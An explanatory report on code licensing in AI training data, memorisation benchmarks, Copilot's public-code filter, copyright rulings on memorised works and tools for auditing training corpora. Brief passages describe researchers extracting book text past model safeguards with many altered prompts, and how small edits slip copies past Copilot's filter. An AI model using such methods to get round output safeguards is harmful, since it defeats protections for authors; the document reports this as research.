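Copyright applies automatically, so code without a licence is "all rights reserved" by default, as Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) point out in *Cracks in The Stack*. Anyone can read such a file on GitHub, but copying, changing or distributing it may require the author's permission. An author who deliberately places code in the public domain gives up those rights. The dataset label "no licence" also includes files whose only notice is in the source code, which the scan doesn't cover.

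Versions 2 and 3 of the dataset try to exclude GPL code, although the GPL lets anyone reuse it on certain conditions. Both include code with no licence unless the author opts out, even though that author has granted no such permission. Lozhkov and colleagues say they left out copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training, and because there was relatively little of it. But the views of people who publish code without a licence are surely at least as uncertain.

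### How much copyleft code gets through

In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) looked for copyleft code in six public datasets. For each programming language, they downloaded up to 10,000 repositories licensed under the GPL or its Affero version, and searched the datasets for exact copies of the files. They also searched the opening comment of each file in the datasets for the names of these licences.

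| Dataset | Described as permissive? | Files that also occur in copyleft repositories | Files whose opening comment names a copyleft licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | yes | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | yes | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | no | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | no | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | no | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | no | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The exact copies are hard to interpret. A GPL project may legitimately include an MIT-licensed library, whose files then count as matches despite their permissive licence. The test also misses copies with changes as small as different indentation. The opening comments are better evidence. In The Stack v1, about 2.1 million files passed the filter despite naming a copyleft licence in their first comment, though some may offer users a choice of licences.

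Katzy and colleagues report that another 5.1 million files in The Stack v1 had comments restricting copying or distribution. That figure probably overcounts unwilling authors, because one of the search phrases, "following conditions are met", is standard wording in the permissive BSD licences.

For The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus tried to establish where each file came from. They used World of Code, an archive of the version histories of most public projects, to find the earliest known copy. About 90 million of the dataset's 583 million distinct files occurred in more than one project. For 67 per cent of these, the earliest copy was in a different project from the one listed in the dataset. In 22 million cases, the two projects also had different types of licence:

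| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest known project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| permissive | none | 10.3 million |
| none | permissive | 9.3 million |
| none | restrictive | 1.9 million |
| permissive | restrictive | 1.0 million |

About 2.9 million files, or 0.5 per cent of the dataset, seem to have started in projects with restrictive licences. The figure for version 1 was much higher, at 6.1 per cent, mainly because it included files that copyleft projects had borrowed from elsewhere. The 0.5 per cent is an estimate, since the count misses edited copies and assumes that a project's licence covers every file in it.

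A larger group, 10.3 million files, went from no licence to a permissive one. Some authors will have added a licence when they moved their own code to a new repository. In other cases, someone may have published another person's code under a licence they had no right to grant.

### Can models name the right licence?

Even a correct licence label may not reach the model. Version 3 stores each file's text in a separate field from its repository and detected licences. If developers train only on the text, the model can learn the licence only from a notice in the file, usually at the top. StarCoder2's first training stage used a context window of about 4,000 tokens, so the model could not see a notice together with a function a thousand lines below it.

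Models memorise licence notices very well, as the results for CodeParrot and StarCoder2 showed. However, the same few notices appear above millions of unrelated functions, so knowing a licence's text is little help in working out which code it covers.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether models can name the licence of code that they reproduce. They first needed a way to recognise reproduction, so they ran a matched comparison on WizardCoder, a model with public training data. It completed 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. Based on the results, the team called a completion "strikingly similar" to the original if it met four conditions:

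1. The body of the original function has more than ten lines.
2. The original has a cyclomatic complexity above 3, which means that it contains several branches or loops.
3. The two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures.
4. They have at least one identical comment.

Only 24 completions met this standard, all for functions in the training data. In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 completions met it, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared these 33 with the originals and, on average, ruled out independent creation for 32.

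The standard seems to produce few false positives, but it misses a lot of copying. For example, a function reproduced without its comments does not count. The functions from outside the training data were also unusually easy to tell apart from those in it, because the team had removed any that even loosely resembled a training function.

The benchmark itself has 4,187 Python functions from widely copied files with clear licence notices. Half of the functions come from files that appear in at least 54 projects. The team gave 14 models the start of each function and asked for the rest. If the result was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the licence. These are some of the results:

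| Model | Strikingly similar completions | Permissive licences named correctly | Copyleft licences named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no cases |
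| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no cases |

The higher scores for permissive licences overstate how well the models identify licences. Of the 3,073 permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, 2,596 are under the Apache 2.0 licence. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would be right about 84 per cent of the time if the functions it reproduced had the same mix of licences. GPT-4o's 85 per cent is no better than that, and Qwen2's 19 out of 20 could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies suppress answers about copyleft licences, but always guessing "Apache 2.0" would produce the same pattern, because that guess is wrong for all copyleft code.

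The prompts also included the comments at the top of the file, where licence notices normally appear. If the notice was still there, a model could get the licence information from the prompt without having memorised it.

The 14 models together reproduced only 25 copyleft functions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about copyleft. Xu and colleagues suggest that StarCoder2 had no copyleft cases because its developers filtered out copyleft code. About 6 per cent of the other models' strikingly similar completions were copyleft. At that rate, a model with 13 such completions would have no copyleft cases about 45 per cent of the time, even without filtering.

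The team combined the results into one score from 0 to 1:

LiCo = (1 × (1 − N) + 2 × P + 4 × C) / 7

N is the number of strikingly similar completions, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and P and C are the accuracies for permissive and copyleft licences. If a model has no cases of one type, its accuracy for that type counts as 1. Llama 3 8B reproduced one function and got its licence wrong, but scored 0.714 because it had no copyleft cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model to name any copyleft licence correctly, scored 0.571. The separate results are therefore more useful than the combined score.

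These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The percentages also describe widely copied functions, which models are especially likely to memorise. A model that can name a licence when asked may still leave it out otherwise, and most people don't ask about licences when they use a coding assistant.

### Filters and code references

A coding assistant can search for the source of an output even if the model can't identify it. In June 2022, GitHub gave Copilot users the option to block suggestions with at least 150 characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). It later added code referencing, which allows such suggestions but shows the user where the matching code is.

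The check compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says the index covers billions of files and that the search must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds. Microsoft also offers the search through its Azure cloud service, so other companies can build it into their AI tools.

If Copilot's output matches public code, the user can see the web addresses of the matching files and any licences found. Copilot's chat includes a link to these details with its answer. For suggestions that appear as someone types, the details go into a log, which is easy to overlook. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions.

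GitHub demonstrates the feature with FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. One sample log lists two matching files, one under GPL 3.0 and the other with no licence found. Another lists one file under the MIT licence and one whose licence is unknown. None of these files is likely to be the original source of such a common exercise, so the user gets a list of places where the code appears and still has to judge whether any licence applies.

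The search has several gaps:

- It covers only public code on GitHub, so it misses private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.
- GitHub updates the index every few months, so new code may be missing.
- For suggestions that appear as the user types, it checks only those the user accepts, and not those the user has altered.
- The licence shown is the one detected in the matching repository. If someone has pasted a GPL file into an MIT project, the user may see only "MIT".

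Small changes defeat such a filter much as they defeat deduplication. If a 12-line function has 480 characters, not counting spaces, three evenly spaced single-character changes leave no unchanged run longer than 120 characters, so a filter with a 150-character minimum would not detect the copy. Renaming a frequently used variable or rounding the coordinates in an OBJ file has the same effect.

Ippolito and colleagues, cited by Katzy and colleagues, found that Copilot's output could get past its own filter. *An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted type 1 and type 2 clones, including copies with renamed variables, and found rates of up to 7.5 per cent in three commercial products. That is well above the rates in LiCoEval, but the tests are too different to compare directly, and a clone of a short, standard function may not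 derive from any particular author's code.

A looser filter would catch more edited copies, but it would also flag more ordinary code. It would still miss functions like the commission table, where the model reproduced the logic in different text.

### Do models owe authors attribution?

Many developers argue that they allowed copying on certain conditions, and that Copilot copies their code without meeting them. Xu and colleagues collect several complaints about Copilot, including one from 2021 that accused it of "laundering" open-source code into commercial products. In October 2022, the programmer Tim Davis reported that Copilot had produced "large chunks of my copyrighted code" without credit or the licence, even with the filter switched on. His code was under the LGPL, a weaker form of copyleft.

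Researchers disagree about what makes it wrong for a model to reproduce licensed code. *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 benchmark, tries to make models produce licensed code and treats close matches as violations of intellectual property. Xu and colleagues object that open-source authors want people to reuse their code, so what matters is whether the user receives and follows the licence.

Crediting the author is a convincing solution for permissive licences, which usually require little more than keeping the notice. It is less convincing for copyleft licences, because a company that distributes a GPL function reproduced by a model may also have to release its own code under the GPL. Credit would not be enough for code without a licence, because the author has not agreed to copying on any terms.

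Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, argue that training on copyleft code is itself a legal and ethical dilemma. BigCode largely avoids that problem by excluding such code, but this doesn't settle whether permissive licences require credit. Under the terms of The Stack v3, users must follow the original licences, including any attribution clauses, and the dataset gives the source of each file to help them. The terms do not explain how to meet those requirements for a model trained on millions of those files.

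Crediting every author in the corpus would produce a list of 173 million repositories, which would not help a user identify the source of a particular output and would include people whose code had no identifiable effect on it. If a model writes a new mesh in the OBJ format, or a standard loop that thousands of people have written, there is no particular author to name. The case for attribution is much stronger when the output is a long, distinctive match, and a search is also most likely to find a source in those cases.

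Sources also disagree about who should do the checking. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) puts the responsibility on the person using the assistant. Xu and colleagues point out that users can't follow a licence they have never been shown, and want developers to supply the information. GitHub divides the responsibility. Copilot reports the matches it finds, and GitHub extends its legal protection to business customers who allow matching code, provided they comply with the licences cited.

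That arrangement works only for matches that the search finds. A company needs a separate tool to look for edited copies. *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches for the likely origin and licence of generated code, and the research presented in OpenChain's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) used SCANOSS, a commercial search platform, to compare model outputs with open-source code. Such tools can find similar code but cannot show which copy came first or whether the person who attached the licence had the right to do so.

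## How have courts treated memorised works and generated code?

Language models raise three separate copyright questions. Developers copy works when they collect and process training data, and that copying may infringe. If the finished model has memorised a work, the model itself may be a copy. And when someone uses the model, the output may infringe copyright or break the conditions of a licence. Most claimants so far have put only some of these questions to a court:

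| Case | Copying for training | The model as a copy | The output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, on song lyrics (Munich, 2025, under appeal) | preparing the data was lawful | infringing copy | infringing |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, on photographs (London, 2025) | claim dropped | not an infringing copy | copyright claim dropped |
| *GEMA v Suno*, on songs (Munich, 2026) | infringing | infringing copy | infringing |
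| *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, on books (California, 2025) | fair use, with limits | no separate ruling | no infringing output shown |
| *Doe v. GitHub*, on source code (US Ninth Circuit, 2026) | no infringement claim | no claim | missing notices are not enough; contract claims remain |

### The claims in Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and the OpenAI model behind it, Codex. They relied on the conditions of their open-source licences. Eleven of the licences that GitHub offers require any copy or derivative work to include the author's name, a copyright notice and the licence text. The programmers did not claim that training on their code infringed copyright. The law firm Skadden (2023) explains that this argument was not open to them because open-source licences generally don't restrict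 how people use the code.

Their main claim used section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or the terms of a licence. People may not intentionally remove this information, or distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it without permission, if they have reason to know that this will assist or hide an infringement. Section 1202 claims generally don't require registration with the US Copyright Office. Ordinary infringement suits normally do, and programmers rarely register their code. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so the company behind a product with millions of users could owe an enormous sum.

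In May 2023, the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed several claims, including fraud (Knowing Machines, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*). He let the claims about removed notices and broken licences proceed, although the programmers had not yet shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code. They then added examples. In January 2024, Tigar dismissed state-law claims such as unjust enrichment because they rested on rights that federal copyright law already protects (Sookman, 2024).

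### Did the outputs have to be identical?

Tigar also dismissed the notice claims in January 2024, because he accepted that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy. The programmers' own description of Copilot counted against them because, according to *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), they had alleged that its output was often verbatim, but even more often "a near-identical copy" with insignificant changes.

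The statute doesn't contain the word "identical". The argument for requiring identical copies anyway is that nobody has removed a notice from a different work that never carried one. The argument against is that someone could delete an author's name, rename one variable and escape liability. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, supports the requirement for language models because exact matches are the cases where removal is clear and the developer could have prevented it. But a single random draw during decoding may determine whether a copied function comes out exact or slightly changed, and that draw has little to do with whether the model memorised the function.

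The programmers tried again and cited a study of memorisation. In June 2024, Tigar cited the same study against them when he permanently dismissed the notice claim. The study had found that Copilot rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use, and did so mostly when the prompt already contained a long excerpt resembling the training data. In September, he allowed an immediate appeal on whether the law requires identical copies.

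### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the panel first held that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. Their complaint included examples that they called "essentially verbatim".

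The plaintiffs lost because, in the panel's view, Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from copies of existing works. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the resulting test, under which a claimant must allege facts showing that a notice was removed or altered, and cannot rely only on a similar work that lacks it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported the defendants in court, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

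The ruling makes good sense for a function that the model has composed. "New work" is a strange description of a long memorised function, but the programmers would still have had difficulty showing that anyone had removed the notice at the top of the file. A model can learn a function from a passage that does not include the notice, in which case nobody deletes anything when the model later writes the function.

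A developer might delete notices earlier, while preparing training data. The programmers raised this "input" theory on appeal, but the panel declined to consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not adequately informed the court that they wanted to pursue it. Another claimant could therefore try the theory with evidence about how a company cleaned its data. Proving intent would still be hard. In the *Kadrey* case against Meta, Chhabria (2025) reasoned that a company can't intend to assist infringement if the use it intends to assist is fair use.

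As of December 2026, the September ruling appears to be the latest in the case. It leaves two claims for breach of contract, one of which concerns the open-source licences. That claim is closer to the programmers' complaint, because it doesn't require proof that anyone removed a notice. The programmers must still show that the licence conditions apply to Copilot's output, presumably by proving that the output was a copy or derivative of their code.

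One day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in asking a judge to reject music publishers' notice-removal claim in a case about memorised song lyrics, according to the news site PayAuthors (2026). The court had scheduled a hearing for 21 October on both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had filed a brief in *Doe*. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomes the decision as a win for programmers and internet users.

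### Munich: the model contains the lyrics

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, but disagreed about whether its models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of them.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's case against OpenAI that the model contained song lyrics. According to Conventus Law, a legal news publisher, GEMA had obtained the lyrics with very simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song. The court compared the answers with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It also relied on computer-science research showing that training data can become embedded in a model's weights. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model that represented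 each song. The court disagreed, holding that it was enough for the lyrics to be fixed in the model in a retrievable form.

German law allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to the preparation of the training data but not to memorisation in the model. Extracting information about how people write lyrics counts as analysis, but keeping the lyrics themselves goes further. Learning a file format differs from memorising a file in the same way. The distinction gives developers a legal reason to reduce memorisation even where training is lawful.

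The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court rejected the idea that a simple prompt makes the user liable. The court granted most of what GEMA asked for, but dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot's attribution of altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to be no decision yet. MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* says the appeal may set a precedent on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Förster (2026) cites a legal scholar who found the Regional Court's view of the model largely convincing, while the technology-law blog TechnoLlama called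 parts of the court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA again, in a case over six songs brought against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some detail and store the rest as numbers that look nothing like the original, yet a picture or song saved in either is still a copy. The judges again heard research on extracting training data.

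The court also found that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright, after discussing the American doctrine of fair use for 30 pages. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. The company must pay damages, according to Rath (2026) in *Klage der Gema*, a report in the newspaper *taz*. The ruling strengthens the Munich position, but it comes from the same court, so it does not show that other German or European courts will agree.

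### London: the model does not contain the photographs

The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them.

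That left a claim about importing and distributing an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the protected work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so they were not an infringing copy.

The Freelance writes that the Munich court "directly contradicted" this ruling. The two courts seem to think differently about models, but they also considered different facts. GEMA presented lyrics that the model had output and argued that they were stored in the weights. Getty argued that a model should count as an infringing copy if making it involved unlawful copying, even if no copy remained. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, so Smith did not have to decide what would follow if a claimant proved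 that a model had memorised a particular work.

In the London case, early versions of Stable Diffusion had memorised Getty's watermarks and sometimes put them on new pictures. Smith found that a few of these infringed Getty's trade marks. A watermark that appears on millions of photographs is like a licence header in code, because a model can reproduce either one without having memorised any of the works that carried it.

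In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so her ruling may not be final in England. The EU's Court of Justice may also influence the German cases. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the Munich court saw no need to consult it in the OpenAI case. But a Hungarian court hearing a dispute between a news publisher and Google had already asked the Court of Justice how EU copyright law applies to training and to a chatbot's answers.

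### Are the files in the computer?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorised works are literally in the model. They start from the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which the work can be perceived or reproduced, with a machine if necessary. A hard drive that holds a model's weights is a material object. If a computer can use those weights to produce a novel, they argue, the drive holds a copy of the novel, just as it would if it held the novel in a compressed file. On this view, the copying happened during training, and a prompt only reveals it.

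AI companies argue that a model's weights hold only statistics. According to Chambers's summary of the Munich case, OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts but reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole.

Llama 3.1 70B is too small to contain all of its training text. Its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while its training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens would take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes. The model could easily contain some of that text, though, since a one-megabyte novel is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the size of the weights. Developers are right that models mostly generalise, but that doesn't tell us whether a model has memorised a particular book or source file.

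Another argument is that nobody can point to the numbers in a model that represent a given text. This is true, but it is also hard to point to the part of a compressed file that represents one sentence. Whether a machine can recover the text seems more relevant to the statutory definition than whether a person can locate it.

The companies also point out that a model produces a text only in response to a prompt, so the user supplies part of the information. How much this matters depends on the prompt. A three-word song title can't contain the rest of the lyrics, so those lyrics must come from the model. If a model needs 450 tokens of a source file to produce the next 50, the user must already have most of that passage.

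The companies' position is strongest for text that a model has memorised but would practically never produce. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code* was of this kind, and it is hard to say that anyone can reproduce it from the model. A court that accepts Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument could reasonably limit it to text that someone can extract in practice.

If a model is a copy of the code it has memorised, anyone who distributes its weights is also distributing that code. To comply with the licences, the distributor would have to know which functions the model had memorised and who wrote them. No court has yet applied the Munich court's reasoning to source code.

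### Memorised output and fair use

Fair use is a defence in US law that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases, who were authors, had not provided compelling evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

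In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. Judge William Alsup was willing to assume that Anthropic's models had memorised their books, but noted that the company filtered the outputs. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing copies. A filter can therefore have legal value even if it leaves the memorised text in the weights. Alsup also held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.

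In *Kadrey v. Meta*, experts tested Llama, and Judge Vince Chhabria found that it could not produce enough of the plaintiffs' books to matter. Even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, Meta's expert obtained no more than about 50 words from any book.

Later research complicates that finding. The four books compared by Cooper and colleagues include *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the writers who sued Meta. About 31 per cent of it passed their test for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B. This does not prove Chhabria wrong, because a model can memorise text that it rarely outputs, and the experts may have used other models and prompts. In June 2026, the plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

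Extracted text is more prominent in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI. The newspaper obtained whole articles from ChatGPT. According to heise's *Autocomplete*, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used misleading prompts, that no ordinary user would do this, and that verbatim reproduction was a rare bug. The case is now part of a larger set of lawsuits in New York, where the defendants have asked for judgment without a trial. In October, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing that request and arguing that the two Californian rulings should not guide the New York court.

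### Memorisation studies as evidence

The kind of memorisation research that is useful in these cases depends on the claim. Someone who argues that a model is itself a copy can use any reliable extraction method, however contrived, because the aim is to find out what the weights contain. For a claim about outputs, what the model produces in ordinary use matters more. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 just by asking the models to continue the text. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they first had to get past the safeguards by submitting 258 altered versions of the instruction, and with GPT-4.1 they needed 5,179. The Gemini and Grok results are therefore much better evidence that a customer might receive the text without trying to get past any safeguards.

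The length and distinctiveness of a match matter for both kinds of claim. Cooper and colleagues warn that some studies overstate extraction by testing very short passages or using prompts that give away the answer, so they recommend a matched comparison. The Munich court needed this less because OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data and the matches were long. A programmer who finds ten familiar lines in Copilot's output has a weaker case.

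According to the original complaint in *Doe v. GitHub*, Codex was given the start of a function called "isEven", completed it, and added three lines to test it, with comments for the expected results. The function is a standard exercise, so a match there would be little evidence of memorisation. But the comment after the last test was an arrow and two question marks, exactly as in an exercise from the textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where the question marks leave the answer for the reader to work out. They were not needed to solve the problem, so they are good evidence that Codex had memorised the exercise, though not that it had memorised anything by the programmers who sued.

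Defendants can also misuse research. A company might argue that a match proves nothing, citing the experiment in which models still completed many sequences after being retrained without them. But near-copies and simple patterns explained most of those completions, so the experiment does little to discount a match on a long, unusual function.

The difficulty of showing which copy a developer used may matter more for a contract claim than for an infringement claim. An author can object to an unauthorised copy even if the developer found it in someone else's repository. But to enforce a particular licence as a contract, the author may have to show that the developer obtained the code under that licence. If another project had pasted the same function under the MIT licence, the developer could say the code came from there.

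## How can a training corpus be audited?

Ideally, a repository owner who wants to enforce a licence would find their file in the training data, with a record of where the model's developer got it. They can do this only if the corpus is public. With a closed model, they have to rely on the model's behaviour and whatever the developer discloses.

### Looking up a file by its hash

Hugging Face gives each text file in The Stack v3 a content ID, which is the 40-character SHA-1 hash of its text. Owners can hash their own file the same way and search for the result. Barring deliberate forgery, a match means the text is identical, whatever the file's name or repository.

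Software Heritage uses a similar identifier, the SWHID, which became an international standard in April 2025, according to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*. As SWHID's *Core identifiers* explains, its hash also covers the word "blob" and the length of the file. For a file that contains only the word "hello" and a line break, the two hashes are:

| | What goes into the hash | Result |
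|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3 | `hello`, line break | `f572d396fae9206628714fb2ce00f72e94f2258f` |
| SWHID | `blob 6`, null byte, `hello`, line break | `ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a` |

Someone who searches The Stack v3 for the hash from a file's SWHID will find nothing, even if the dataset contains the file. SWHIDs for whole versions of a project use the same hash as Git's commit IDs, which The Stack v3 also records.

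Hash searches miss every edited copy, because changing one character gives an unrelated hash. They can also miss an unedited file, because Git sometimes converts line endings when it downloads a repository, so the copy on the owner's computer may differ from the published one.

A match in The Stack v3's file list doesn't always mean that the text is in the dataset. The list also gives content IDs for the text files whose language the software could not identify, but Hugging Face left out their contents. Conversely, a file may be missing from the training set only because a near-duplicate took its place. To check for this, the owner can:

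1. Look up the hash in the full corpus. The entry lists every repository with an identical copy and gives the number of the near-duplicate cluster.
2. Collect the content IDs of all the files in that cluster.
3. Search for those IDs in the training set.

If one of them is there, the training set probably contains a near-copy of the file, perhaps under someone else's name and licence.

BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* is much easier to use but less informative. The user enters a GitHub username and chooses a version of the dataset, and the program looks for that name in a list of repositories without examining the files. If it finds nothing, it reports "No, your code is not in The Stack". This can be wrong, because someone else's repository may contain a copy. A positive result doesn't show which files passed the filters. The page does show that BigCode trained the first StarCoder on version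 1.2 and StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1.

### Searching the full text

A full-text index can find a fragment even if the rest of the file has changed. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index built on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of text positions. Nasr and Carlini's team used the same data structure to check model outputs. The *Infini-gram* index takes seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

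According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public search service covers the training data of OLMo 2 32B and several older collections, including The Pile and RedPajama. In mid-2026, the page did not list Olmo 3's training data or any version of The Stack. The service matches only whole tokens, so a search for the letter "a" doesn't find it inside other words.

It can also search for several strings close together, by default no more than 100 tokens apart. This partly makes up for the lack of approximate matching. For example, searching for "Sofia", "Varna" and "Plovdiv" together could find rewritten versions of the sales commission function if the programmers kept the city names.

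*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes raw bytes instead of tokens, so a match can start anywhere. Its FM-index stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, and reconstructs the other entries during a search. This makes the index 44 per cent of the size of the text, but slows searches. Counting the matches for a 1,000-character string took 8 seconds in one corpus and 25 in another.

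The team indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, in 50 days on one machine. At that rate, indexing The Stack v3's training set would take two to three weeks and about 7 terabytes of storage, which many universities could afford.

Xu and colleagues used the index to look for benchmark questions in web data, and the same measure would work for source files. They cut a text into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculate the share that occur in the corpus:

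η = pieces found / all pieces

Under one definition, a text is "clean" if its score, η, is below 20 per cent and "dirty" if it is at least 80 per cent. Licence headers and common idioms could give source code a high score even if its pieces came from thousands of unrelated files. An owner would need to check whether many of the pieces came from the same document.

### Tracing an output

OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer instead of the owner's file. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches the full training data of the Allen Institute's models:

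1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those made up of the rarest tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

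These rules work much better for prose than for code. A stretch can't continue past a line break or a full stop, so OLMoTrace would show an exact copy of a ten-line function as separate lines at best. It would also split "response.json()" at the dot. An OBJ line such as "v 0.123 0.234 0.345" would break at each decimal point, leaving pieces like "123 0." made of very common tokens. The second step would probably discard these pieces, so OLMoTrace could miss a mesh that the model had reproduced in full.

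It can also return irrelevant documents. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the model for a short biography of himself. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about someone else.

OLMoTrace's developers warn that a document matching the output did not necessarily cause it. Influence functions are meant to estimate how much individual training documents affected an output. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers applying them to a model's answers to benchmark questions. But they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens, so they can't replace a search of the whole corpus.

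### Finding edited copies

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested a search designed to match a code fragment to files even when variables have been renamed. A small language model converts code into lists of numbers that are similar for similar files. The search finds the 100 files whose lists are closest to the fragment's, then ranks them with Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing hashes every run of five characters, keeps a selection of the hashes and measures how many two texts share. Renaming a variable changes only some of the hashes, so a renamed copy can still share others with the original.

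The team took fragments from 100,000 files in The Stack v2 and replaced some of the frequently used names with random ones. They then measured how high each search ranked the original file. A file in first place scores 100 per cent, second place scores 50, third place 33, and so on. The averages were:

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
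| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each new name breaks an exact match, so OLMoTrace can match only short pieces that occur in many files. The difference in the table may be slightly too large, because the right-hand column appears to come from a test in which only half of the fragments had new names, but more renaming had only a small effect on the new search.

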